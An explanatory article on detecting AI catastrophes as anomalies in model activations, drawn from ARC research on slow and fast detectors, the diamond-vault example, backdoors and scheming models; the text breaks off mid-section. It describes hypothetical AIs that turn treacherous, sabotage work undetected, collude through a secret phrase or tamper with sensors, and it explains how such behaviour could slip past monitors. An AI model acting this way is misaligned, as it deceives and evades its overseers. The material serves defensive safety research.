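# Detecting AI Catastrophes Quickly as Anomalies in Model Activations

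## The problem: the reliable check is too slow to run every time

Anomaly detection on model activations is a proposed method for catching an AI system while it is doing something disastrous. Most current AI models are neural networks, which process an input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activations. Developers record the activations on inputs where they trust the model's behaviour. Once the model is in use, a program compares each new set of activations with that record and flags any that look very different. A flag is only weak evidence that something is wrong, so the flagged case goes to a slower, more careful check before anyone acts on the model's output.

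Many of the ideas behind the method come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. ARC's researchers started with a hypothetical case in which someone has a trustworthy way to tell whether an AI's proposed action would be disastrous, but the check takes a thousand times as much computing as the AI needed to come up with the action. Running the check every time would make the AI too slow to be useful, while running it only occasionally would leave most actions unchecked.

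### Catastrophes and slow detectors

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic "if it must never occur in the real world", such as destroying all life on Earth. A footnote classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic. Christiano's earlier *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) set a lower threshold. Its example of an event that nobody should accept even once was a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Someone therefore has to choose which behaviours count as catastrophic, and a detector can be no better than that choice.

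Christiano also required that the AI have made a terrible decision in circumstances it could plausibly face, not merely had bad luck. In a cartoonish example from the research notes *low vs high stakes alignment*, an AI has not acted catastrophically if aliens come to Earth, but it has if it invited them to invade.

ARC's running example is an engineering assistant, M, that takes a project description x and suggests an action M(x). It must never suggest a catastrophic action, such as building a doomsday device. A catastrophe detector C takes M(x) as input and outputs 1 if the action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. ARC assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful M can exist that never triggers it. Developers can use C while they train M, but it takes too long to run on every output afterwards. A reliable detector with this limitation is called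 a slow catastrophe detector.

A check can be too "slow" in two ways. In ARC's version, it takes too many resources to run every time. In Christiano's, it takes too long, because the judge was something like a quality-assurance engineer and an AI can't wait mid-action for an engineer to review its next move. A resource-intensive check can still clear a handful of suspicious cases, but a check that takes longer than the situation allows can't clear any unless the system has a safe way to wait.

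ARC's default picture of such a detector uses two models. The stronger model, U (for untrusted), is fast and capable, but its developers can't rule out that it is working against them. The weaker model, T (for trusted), gets far more time than U had. T can examine each part of U's proposed action, ask U what the parts are for, check the answers for inconsistencies, and run its own experiments. It can also treat anything it doesn't understand as potentially catastrophic. ARC hopes that enough extra time will make up for T's lesser ability.

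If U is much more capable than T, U might propose a catastrophic action that T fails to recognise. The Alignment Research Center thinks the situation is tolerable if T has at least some small chance of detecting such actions, since a malicious model would then set off the alarm more often than a benign one. But if there are catastrophic actions that T has no chance of detecting, and U can identify them, U can choose one of those. T can also mistake harmless actions for catastrophes, much as carefully altered images fool image classifiers. Finally, a trusted model that reasons for a week alongside a thousand copies of itself is in some sense a new system, and it's not obvious that we can trust it as we trust the original model.

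ARC says it does not know how to build a slow detector C with the properties it wants. Its plan for strengthening an imperfect C itself relies on mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging cases where a model produces its output for a different internal reason than it did on trusted inputs. The aim would be to separate actions that are benign from actions the model chose because they look benign. Since no one has a slow detector ready for very capable models, it is best treated as an assumption that makes the rest of the problem precise.

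### Why the check has to happen during use

If C ran as fast as U, the operator could put C between U and the world and block whatever C flagged. That would leave little of the problem to solve, so ARC assumes only a detector that is reliable but slow.

In theory, developers could use the slow detector only during training. Christiano described a procedure that searches every possible environment before each real episode, runs the AI in each one, and trains it against any catastrophic result. The procedure converges, but the search is exponential, so nobody could run it on a realistic problem. The practical substitute is adversarial training, in which a team or another AI looks for inputs that make the model misbehave, and developers train the misbehaviour away. This does nothing about inputs that the search misses. Users may try something new or search harder than the developers did, and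 a capable model may behave well whenever it suspects a test. It could even behave well until it sees a signal that no tester can fake. The example in *low vs high stakes alignment* is a blockchain of a length that will exist by 2030 but that nobody can practically produce before then.

Random testing can easily miss rare catastrophes. Suppose U acts catastrophically once in a million actions, and the developers can run C on only 10,000 of them. The chance that they see no catastrophe is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. If U then takes ten million actions in use, they should expect about ten catastrophes.

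The large advantage of a check during use over all of this is that nobody has to guess the dangerous input. U has just received it, so the detector can look at what U's layers did with it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes this point about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only when a trigger is present. (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) ARC expects that recognising a trigger when it arrives will be "radically easier" than working out whether an idle model has a backdoor.

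### The fast version of the task

Fast catastrophe detection is the task of deciding, in about U's own running time, whether the slow detector would flag U's action. A fast detector F sees the input and U's activations, and it has to meet these conditions:

- When C would flag the action, F almost always flags it too.
- When C would pass the action, F usually passes it, though it may raise some false alarms.
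- F costs about as much to run as U does, and far less than C.

This may be possible because U learned to do the same kind of work that T does slowly. If U can distinguish good answers from bad ones, its activations probably already contain information about whether an answer is good. Reading that information out might take much less computation than working it out from scratch.

Safe distillation is a special case that defines catastrophe more precisely. Distillation means training a fast model, here U, to reproduce the answers of a slower one, here T. Any disagreement with T counts as a catastrophe, so the slow detector runs T on the same input and checks whether the answers match. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes safe distillation as a variant of mechanistic anomaly detection for situations where someone can formally specify what they want to find out.

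*Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* uses a human, or a trusted team of humans and AI, in the role of T. The goal is a fast model whose answers are close to the trusted ones on average and never catastrophic. The paper illustrates the second requirement with the question of whether a nuclear weapon made from an unfamiliar material would ignite the atmosphere. Wrongly answering no would be a disaster but would barely change the model's average accuracy.

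The drawback of the sharper target is that it counts harmless disagreements as catastrophes. That's reasonable for yes-or-no questions with one right answer, but it makes little sense for essays, where two good answers can differ in every sentence.

It is also unclear how T helps anyone build F, beyond defining what F should catch. Suppose U is a strong chess network and T is an exhaustive search through every continuation of the game, which would take too long to run. The two will often choose the same move, but U's activations need not contain anything that corresponds to a step of the search. Knowing how T works therefore doesn't show where in U to look for an intention to lose on purpose. The anomaly approach needs only a supply of cases that people have good reason to trust, and it doesn't try to match U's reasoning to T's.

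### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The trusted set is a supply of examples on which people believe the model behaves well, perhaps because they wrote the inputs themselves or ran the slow check on each one. An anomaly detector learns only from this set and scores every new case by how far it departs from the examples in it.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, though real layers have thousands. The activations average (10, 10) over the trusted set, and a new input produces (13, 14). We can use the straight-line distance between these points, √(3² + 4²) = 5, as the score.

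Now suppose a tester knows the truth about six more cases. The four harmless ones score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the two real failures score 5 and 9. The operator has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of real failures that it flags.

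| Threshold | Harmless cases flagged | False positive rate | Failures flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 7 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 1 of 2 | 50% |

No threshold classifies every case correctly here, because one harmless case scores higher than one of the failures. Researchers often measure this kind of overlap with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The example has eight such pairs. The failure at 9 scores higher than all four harmless cases and the failure at 5 scores higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead an operator, who has to pick one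 threshold and accept its error rates.

Missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. With the threshold at 4, the harmless case that scored 6 goes to the slow detector, which clears it, and the operator loses some time and money. With the threshold at 7, the failure that scored 5 takes effect without going to the slow detector, and a catastrophe is by definition something that must not happen even once. So the operator sets the threshold low and accepts false alarms. This two-stage check saves time and money only if the first detector doesn't flag everything, since the slow detector would then run on every case.

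The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts the trade for at least one important danger, a model that pretends to be benign during training and turns on its operators later. ARC suggests that it may be fine in that case to flag every situation unlike the training data and apply extra oversight. It also says a flag would not be enough if the people who receive it have no adequate way to judge the case, or if shutting the system down for a while might itself cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI that is landing an aircraft can't pause for an hour while T runs.

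### The argument for using anomalies

A more direct way to read activations is to use a supervised probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations with labelled examples of the behaviour they want to catch. The probe can learn which differences matter, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, developers have to stage or imagine the examples. An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of the catastrophe. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the approach as flagging departures from expected patterns without assuming any specific trigger. In an interview by Filan (2023), the ARC researcher Mark Xu discussed the hope that noticing strange things inside a network could give some warning if the model is about to turn on its operators. But a detector that has never seen a failure can't tell whether an anomaly is dangerous or harmless.

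In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan that is mostly on hold, and adds that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) says that when a model fails today, people cannot tell from its activations that something has gone wrong. Both assessments are relative to ARC's goal of explaining mathematically why a model does what it does. Researchers can build and test a much cruder tool, a statistical score on activations, without such an explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* concludes that these cruder tools may be effective where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs advances in both detection and evaluation.

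*low vs high stakes alignment* briefly describes the cruder proposal, which is to build a "fast catastrophe detector", allow it a few false positives, and hope that catastrophes are cases of an AI acting anomalously. The argument has five premises when spelled out.

1. When a model acts catastrophically, the computation behind the action is unlike the computation behind its behaviour on the trusted set.
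2. Unusual computation leaves unusual activations.
3. A score that is cheap to compute can pick up the difference.
4. The score flags few enough harmless cases that the operator can afford to put every flagged case through the slow detector.
5. Developers can test the detector well enough to rely on it, even though the failures it is there to catch almost never occur.

If all five hold, an operator can score every action, run the slow detector only on the flagged ones, and expect, with good reason, to catch every catastrophe the slow detector would recognise.

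The premises fail with different consequences. If a catastrophe can come from ordinary computation, leave ordinary activations, or get an ordinary score, it passes unflagged, and improving the slow detector doesn't help because it never runs on that case. If there are too many false alarms, the procedure is safe but still too slow. If the testing premise fails, the detector might work perfectly, but its developers would have no good reason to depend on it. If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 59%.

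## What counts as an anomaly: unusual inputs, activations and reasons

The first two premises are about unusual computation and unusual activations, and it's easy to confuse both with unusual inputs. These are three different properties:

- An input is unusual if it is unlike the inputs in the trusted set.
- Activations are unusual if they are far from the ones the model computed on the trusted set.
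- A reason is unusual if the model arrives at its output in a way that didn't produce such outputs on the trusted set.

In the interview by Filan, Xu introduced the subject with the example of a factory that makes widgets. The owner knows that the average widget is fine, but not what every bad one looks like. So the factory measures each widget and throws out any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. This doesn't help if a bad widget can have perfect measurements. An AI's output might be bad in a way that no available measurement picks up, so Xu wants to look for anomalies in the reasoning behind it.

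A model can handle an unusual input in a normal way. Xu gives the example of a model that learned to add during training and then receives larger numbers than it has ever seen. If the model adds them with the same algorithm, Xu doesn't want the input flagged as an anomaly. A detector that measures distance between activations might flag it anyway, because larger numbers could easily produce larger activations.

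Conversely, the input and output can both look ordinary while the reason for the output is new. Imagine that one AI reviews another's messages, and that both treat the phrase "as discussed on Tuesday" as a secret signal to let a message through. A message with this phrase looks like any other business email. The reviewer reports no problems, as it does almost every time, but here it does so because of the signal.

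Mechanistic anomaly detection is about the third kind of anomaly. The name means detecting mechanistic anomalies, by whatever method works.

### The diamond in the vault

The standard example comes from the Alignment Research Center's original report on eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, who founded the center, used it again in a 2022 post to explain mechanistic anomaly detection. A diamond sits in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. The owner wants to keep the diamond safe and would like to choose security measures using an AI model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. But the model predicts only what the cameras will show, so it might predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake.

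The owner has a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. Christiano asks why the model predicts such pictures on this set. They are unlikely to come about by accident, since each picture is a precise pattern of millions of pixels, and the diamond has to look consistent across camera angles and over time. He wants a "mechanistic explanation", which shows how the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and inputs lead to this pattern, rather than the answer that developers trained the model to match reality. If the model simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflecting off atoms, and that the atoms in a diamond stay in a stable arrangement.

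Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the old explanation doesn't apply. The two frames match because the robber studied the diamond and made a copy that reflects light the same way. If the robber feeds false pictures to the cameras instead, the explanation also fails, because the cameras no longer capture light from the vault.

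The normal explanation for why the diamond stays on camera fails even if a thief swaps in a perfect replica, down to the position of each atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them. The swap is a huge disturbance that someone carefully engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged. Christiano suspects that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason. If an action did keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, he thinks we could plausibly define that action as not stealing it.

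### The definition

Christiano's general version starts with a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output. In the vault example, f(x) could be the probability the model assigns to the diamond appearing safe in situation x. On a trusted set D, f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. For a new input x*, Christiano asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

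Suppose the average output E[f] is 0.70 and the output f(x*) is 0.95, a difference of 0.25. If the usual reasons, such as a locked door and an alert guard, explain only 0.05 of this, the other 0.20 comes from something new. If they explain all 0.25, the case is normal, even if the input looks odd. An output equal to the average can also be anomalous. If the usual reasons would have lowered the prediction to 0.40 but it came out at 0.70, something else must have added 0.30.

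A program could flag a prediction made for an unusual reason even if nobody knew what the model's components represent. Suppose the model has three components. The first switches on when the diamond is in the vault, and the second when a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of the diamond. The third switches on when either of the others does, and it makes the model predict a diamond on camera. No one uses a screen in the trusted set, so a researcher who studies the model on that set will find only the link from the first component to the third. If an input then switches on the third component but not the first, that link can't explain why, and the program can flag the input.

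Real networks don't come with such neat components, so ARC needs a general definition of an explanation. Its attempt relies on a hypothetical algorithm called a heuristic estimator, which estimates a quantity from whatever arguments it is given. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. Without any arguments, the estimator should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so it estimates the sum as 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimator gives the correct sum, 78.

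For a neural network, the arguments would be facts about its weights and inputs, and the quantity might be how often it predicts a safe diamond. But it is hard to say what a good estimator must do. One natural requirement is that its errors average out over many problems. The same paper shows that even in a fairly simple case, meeting this requirement with a linear formula takes a calculation that probably can't be done efficiently.

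### Testing for good reasons without knowing which are good

Even with a definition of a reason, someone would have to decide which reasons are acceptable. A model may have thousands of reasons, and a few may be bad even on the trusted set. The Alignment Research Center has a procedure for a simplified case in which N reasons can make the diamond appear safe, with probabilities p1, p2, ..., pN. No two occur together, so the diamond appears safe with probability p1 + ... + pN. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but people who prepared the trusted set carefully may be confident that the bad ones make up at most a small fraction ε of this total probability.

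1. List every set of reasons whose probabilities add up to at least (1 − ε)(p1 + ... + pN). ARC calls these sets "plausibly good", because any of them could be the full set of good reasons.
2. When the diamond appears safe on a new input, calculate how much of that effect each plausibly good set explains.
3. Take the lowest of these figures. If a plausibly good set fails to explain the effect, assume that the diamond appears safe for an abnormal reason.

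Taking the lowest figure makes the test cautious. If bad reasons make up no more than ε of the total, the list includes the true set of good reasons. That set explains none of an effect that comes entirely from bad reasons, so the lowest figure is zero and the test flags the case.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 80% of trusted cases. The lock holds in 50%, a guard stops the robber in 20%, an alarm scares the robber away in 8%, and someone tampers with the cameras in 2%. If ε is 5%, a plausibly good set must add up to at least 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. It can leave out reasons worth up to 0.04, so tampering is the only reason it can omit. When a guard saves the diamond, every plausibly good set explains the result and the case passes. When someone tampers with the cameras, the set of the lock, the guard and the alarm does not explain the result, so the test flags the case. The test requires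 no information about which of the four reasons is tampering.

| Tolerance ε | Minimum for a plausibly good set | Reasons that cause a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.792 | None |
| 5% | 0.760 | Tampering |
| 15% | 0.680 | Tampering, alarm |

Tampering makes up 2.5% of the total here (0.02 out of 0.80), so a tolerance of 1% is too low to catch it. A tolerance of 15% is high enough to cause false positives involving the alarm.

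The procedure also depends on what counts as a set of reasons. ARC wants choosing a set to be like picking terms out of a sum, not like sorting individual cases into good and bad at will. If cases could be sorted at will, someone could always choose a set that covers the trusted cases but not the new one, so the test would flag every new case.

Even with a sensible list of reasons, the test can flag an ordinary input. Christiano imagines a tolerance of one in a billion and a model with a billion equally important reasons, perhaps a billion types of object permanence (the tendency of things to stay where they are). On a new input, the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168. This reason makes up exactly a billionth of the total, so a plausibly good set of reasons can leave it out, and the test then can't distinguish this case from tampering. If every ordinary case depended on just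 one of these reasons, the test would flag them all.

One remedy is to make ε smaller. At half a billionth, no plausibly good set could leave out any of the reasons, but people would need to be that much surer that the trusted set is clean. The other remedy is to have the AI propose a range of plans that work for the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions, so that leaving out any one reason makes little difference. ARC considers this kind of false positive "quantitatively mild and extremely manageable". It is more worried about false positives that arise when an AI protects the diamond in a new but legitimate way.

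### Whether different reasons can always be told apart

Two reasons may be clearly different even if there is no fast way to tell which one applies. The best example in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random smaller number a and calculates the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes. Every prime passes, and almost every other number fails for most choices of a.

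But a few numbers that aren't prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same output for 561 and 563, even though 561 passes because of that coincidence and 563 passes because it is prime.

Better tests can separate the two quickly, but someone who had discovered only the Fermat test would have no obvious way to turn it into a better one. Similarly, real diamonds and tampered cameras might lead an AI to the same prediction, with nothing in the model that readily separates the two cases. Asking the model which case it was would then not help, since in some sense it wouldn't have that information.

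Christiano had no example of two clearly different reasons that no known efficient method could tell apart. Still, he put the chance at only about 20% that some general principle that different reasons can be told apart efficiently is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Activations as a stand-in for reasons

A fast detector has to work before there is a theory of explanation. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* proposes experiments that don't need a principled definition of "reasons". The simplest substitute for a reason is the distance between new activations and the trusted ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, also use a model's internal features to look for anomalies. This approach takes little compute and doesn't require a list of reasons or an estimate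 of how many are bad.

The drawback is that the distance doesn't depend on f, so it measures how unusual the activations are whether or not the unusual part affected the output. If a customer writes to an English-language support bot in Icelandic, the bot's activations may be far from normal even though it looks up the order and answers as usual.

A new reason can also produce a low anomaly score. Suppose one activation is always between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10 on the trusted set, with a mean of 5, and the next layer starts a harmful behaviour only when the value is between 4 and 6. An input that produces exactly 5 triggers the behaviour, but its distance from the mean is zero, the lowest possible score. The Mahalanobis distance, which scales by the data's spread, would also be zero. A detector on the next layer might give the input a higher score if neurons that were inactive on the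 trusted set become active there.

Whether a detector can catch tampering depends on which layers it covers. In the three-component model of the vault, the first two components distinguish the honest case from the tampering case, but the third is on in both. A detector that records only the third component can't tell the two cases apart.

If a network carries out a different computation, its activations must differ in at least one layer. But the difference can be tiny compared with the ordinary variation between harmless inputs. Whether it matters also depends on what the network does with it, which depends on the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point about sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that break activations into simpler features. These methods identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the network's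 parameters implement the mechanisms.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to get closer to mechanisms with influence functions. Roughly, these estimate how much the model's output on one example would change if developers gave another example more weight in training. If the model's outputs on two examples depend on the same parameters in the same way, that is some evidence that the model handles both with the same mechanism. A new input with no such connection to the trusted set would count as anomalous, even if its activations looked ordinary.

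### Recognising a backdoor when someone uses it

Backdoors are useful for testing all of these methods because researchers know that the model has two different reasons for its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center describes a model trained to do a normal task on a clean dataset and to output large numbers on a second, "backdoor" dataset. The defender gets a new input and must decide whether the output is large because of the backdoor. In a harder version, the defender must commit to a detection method before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. If the defender won reliably, Christiano would consider it meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model.

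Finding a backdoor in a model that isn't in use is a different task from detecting one when it is triggered. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, participants receive a model and must determine whether it has a backdoor, or find an input that triggers it. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities. A detector that runs during use avoids this search, but it gives no warning before the attack and has to run on every input.

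Christiano thinks backdoors are much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately cares about, so he also suggests cases where a language model could naturally write the same text for two different reasons. A character in a story might answer a question incorrectly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model has inferred that the character wouldn't. Or the model might write that one event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04 because it thinks they were a minute apart, or because it thinks someone scheduled the second for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. A detector given only examples of the first reason in each case should flag examples of the second.

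### Why not just use the distilled model?

A commenter on the post *Seven strategies for tackling the hard part of the alignment* raised a more basic objection. Suppose developers distill a smaller model m from a large model M, and detect anomalies by rejecting M's answer whenever it differs too much from m's. They could simply use m instead. Running one model rather than two would take less compute, and they would always get an answer. The one possible advantage the commenter saw in keeping M is that its answers may be better when the two models roughly agree.

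The reply was that a mechanistic detector should flag M's answer only if M produced it for a different immediate reason, which could reduce false alarms. Suppose the models disagree on 80 of 1,000 questions, 79 times because M found a better answer and once because it is sabotaging the work. Comparing outputs would flag all 80, while a perfect test of reasons would flag only the sabotage and let users keep the 79 better answers. Measuring the distance between activations instead might also flag many of the 79, if M's better answers come with unfamiliar activations.

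The objection also assumes that m is trustworthy. In ARC's version of safe distillation, the distilled model is U, the one that might be working against its developers. If the developers had a fast copy of T that they could trust, they wouldn't need a detector.

*Seven strategies* presents using smaller models directly as promising. It argues that when a model betrays its users, the model's computation must differ in some way from what developers observed before release. Removing the parts of the network that ordinary tasks don't need might therefore remove the harmful behaviour too, without anyone having to identify it. Networks pruned this way tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. The post suggests that this may be an advantage for safety, but users would also lose good answers to harmless new questions.

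## Must a catastrophe look unusual?

A model computes different things when it answers one question honestly and another treacherously, but it also does so for any two harmless questions. So the first premise must be that the treacherous computation differs from the trusted ones by more than they differ from each other, or in a way that they never do. The second premise is that this difference shows up in the activations. Nobody can test either premise on a real catastrophe, so most of the evidence consists of arguments about imagined models, plus a few theorems.

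### The case for a visible turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "treacherous turn" for an AI that behaves well while people can still stop it and turns on them once they can't. The Alignment Research Center imagines one in a network that predicts videos but secretly picks whatever output it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it predicts accurately because it works out that it has to do so to survive. After release, it deliberately gives wrong answers that help a robot rebellion, because that now leads to more paperclips.

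The network uses many of the same parts before and after the turn, since it needs its model of the world both to make predictions and to plan deception. But on the trusted set, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After the turn, its answers vary with its strategy. An explanation of the honest answers would therefore not cover the dishonest ones, and Christiano hopes that a detector could tell the two apart.

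Filan put a harder case to Mark Xu. Suppose a model plans every day to play nice until day 50 and then take over. Developers train it until day 40 and use it until day 60. On day 50 the model is still following the same plan, so it isn't obvious that anything about its reasoning is new.

Xu replied that an explanation of the model's good behaviour would have to include that its date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails, even if nobody can tell what the model will do next. His rough rule is to flag anything that was constant on the trusted set and then changes. This suits a score on activations quite well, because it is easy to notice when a neuron that was always off switches on. But the rule also produces false alarms. Xu gives the example of a model trained only on dates before 2023 that then receives the date 2024.

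There is little direct evidence about what a natural turn would look like inside a network. The evaluators in TrojAI, a research programme on hidden backdoors, tried to produce one by training agents in simple environments that contained an observer and rewarded a turn. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), no agent learned to turn by itself, though the team could easily plant the behaviour with poisoned data or by having agents imitate it. A planted turn might be easier or harder to spot than one a model learned on its own.

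### A schemer may never change its reasons

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, argued later that year that a scheming model can one day betray its users for the same reason it was helpful on the trusted set. Such a model always takes whichever action helps it gain power in the long run.

Xu could answer that something must have changed, such as the model's belief about whether it would get away with a betrayal. Matolcsi's objection is about how broadly to define "the usual reason". If it means the precise steps the model went through on trusted inputs, both a betrayal and a lot of ordinary work count as new. If it means something as broad as "whatever serves the model's goals", neither does. Matolcsi allowed that some definition in between might catch the betrayal without too many false alarms, but he never understood why ARC believed one had to exist.

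Filan had raised much the same problem with Xu. Someone who learns a new board game is reasoning as before only if we describe their reasoning very abstractly. At that level of abstraction, a model that has always waited for its chance is also reasoning as before when it finally takes it. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection".

How much the objection matters depends on how the schemer decides when to betray. The day-50 planner has a switch that never changed on the trusted set, so a detector could flag the change when it happens. Another model might estimate its chance of getting caught before every action and betray only when the estimate is below 4%. If its estimates on trusted inputs range from 5% to 100%, an input that lowers the estimate to 3% would lead to a catastrophe, even though the activations that encode the estimate would barely leave their usual range. The model would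 still have to plan the betrayal, which might produce less familiar activations unless it has planned similar things before.

As Matolcsi pointed out, a schemer may well have already committed small, undetected acts of subversion on the trusted set. If an AI working as an engineer leaves a subtle weakness in one of every 200 programs and reviewers miss them all, a trusted set of 10,000 programs will contain about 50 acts of sabotage. A detector trained on that set will treat this kind of sabotage as normal. ARC's procedure for testing reasons would need a tolerance above 0.5% to flag the sabotage, and it would then also flag harmless reasons that are equally rare. Matolcsi thought it was probably impossible to make a training set that is diverse enough to be useful but contains no misbehaviour.

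Christiano's recent *Returning to ARC* makes this more worrying. It describes how a takeover might come from models that seek reward and merely try harder to avoid penalties for cheating. He writes that "nothing interesting or conceptually surprising" has to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government. Christiano was discussing whether early failures would show researchers how to fix later ones, not whether a detector would notice a takeover. But if he is right, and the trusted set contains cheating that nobody spotted, a takeover could be a larger version of something the detector has learned to accept.

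Christiano's 2026 reply to Matolcsi deals in part with what an explanation may take for granted. ARC used to expect that its explanations would have to accept some facts about a model as brute facts, for example that a chess network treats a queen as worth nine pawns. This was frightening because an explanation could then also accept "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact, and so account for a scheming model's good behaviour without mentioning the scheme.

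ARC now thinks it must explain everything that happens inside the model's computation, and can take only facts about the data for granted. It is a simple fact about text that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", but the claim that a model always behaves nicely when people ask it to is about as complicated as the model itself. A method that penalizes complex assumptions would therefore try to derive the nice behaviour from the model's machinery for planning, memory and inference.

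If this worked, an explanation of a schemer's good behaviour would have to include its plan, and people might discover the plan before the model acted on it. Nobody has such a method yet. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. ARC says that much of what it now considers central doesn't appear in earlier public accounts of its research, including Matolcsi's. But the scheming objection doesn't depend on the details of ARC's research. It applies at least as strongly to a statistical score on activations, which treats everything about the trusted set as normal without explaining any of it.

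### When harmless behaviour is new

The opposite mistake is to flag a new but legitimate solution. In the Alignment Research Center's vault example, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because the AI stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever defence is as new as tampering. Christiano worries that a detector could "work too well" and rate both as equally suspicious.

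In Matolcsi's example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras show a diamond because there is one, but the trusted set contained no nanobots, and almost everything about how the diamond stayed there is new. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition could count tampering as an anomaly and the nanobot defence as normal.

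Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a detector that learns only from examples would flag the nanobots, but they disagreed with him about how often this kind of thing would happen. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill. Others at ARC thought it would take something stranger. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could try to predict, or even an idea of what one would look like. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, replied that false positives were among the objections that concerned him most, but that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them.

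Part of the answer may be that good models generalise. Filan asked Xu about an AI journalist reporting on a coup unlike any it has seen. Xu would want the detector to flag the AI if it started making things up out of loyalty to one side, but not if it still looked at the evidence and described what it found. Filan wasn't convinced that this covers an AI in the position of the military command, because it would have to think about problems it had never faced. Similarly, if a meteor is heading for Earth, people want the AI to do something unprecedented about it, but not to use the distraction to start a rebellion.

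Xu therefore wants to examine only part of the chain of causes. The AI may keep the diamond in the vault for any reason, but the diamond has to appear on camera for the normal reason. For example, if the devil demands a game of chess for the diamond, the AI may learn chess and win. Filan replied that applying this to a single large network would first require finding the part that evaluates plans, which might be about as hard as finding the mechanisms themselves. An anomaly score computed on all of a model's activations doesn't separate these parts of the chain, so it would probably flag the chess game as an anomaly.

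Christiano also replies that harmless novelty matters less if the danger is a treacherous turn, since people can then flag anything unfamiliar and apply oversight to it. In Xu's routine for this, people list the mechanisms they saw in training, inspect any new ones, and add those that are harmless to the list. If new cases come from the same distribution as a trusted set of a million, Xu expects a false positive rate of roughly one in a million.

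That figure seems right for a single rare mechanism, but a model may have many. A standard estimate of the chance that the next case involves a new mechanism is the share of past cases whose mechanism appeared exactly once. If 1,000 of the million trusted cases each used a mechanism found in no other case, the estimate is 0.1%, a thousand times Xu's figure. The actual chance would be higher if the world had changed since the developers collected the data.

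### Half-finished tampering

The most specific proposal for telling a nanobot defence from tampering relies on the fact that tampering must fool several sensors at once. In the version Xu described to Filan, a camera and a scale each indicate a diamond in half of the trusted cases. If the readings were independent, both sensors would indicate a diamond in 25% of cases. They do so in 50%, because the same diamond causes both readings. When someone fakes the readings, the sensors agree only because two separate manipulations happen together.

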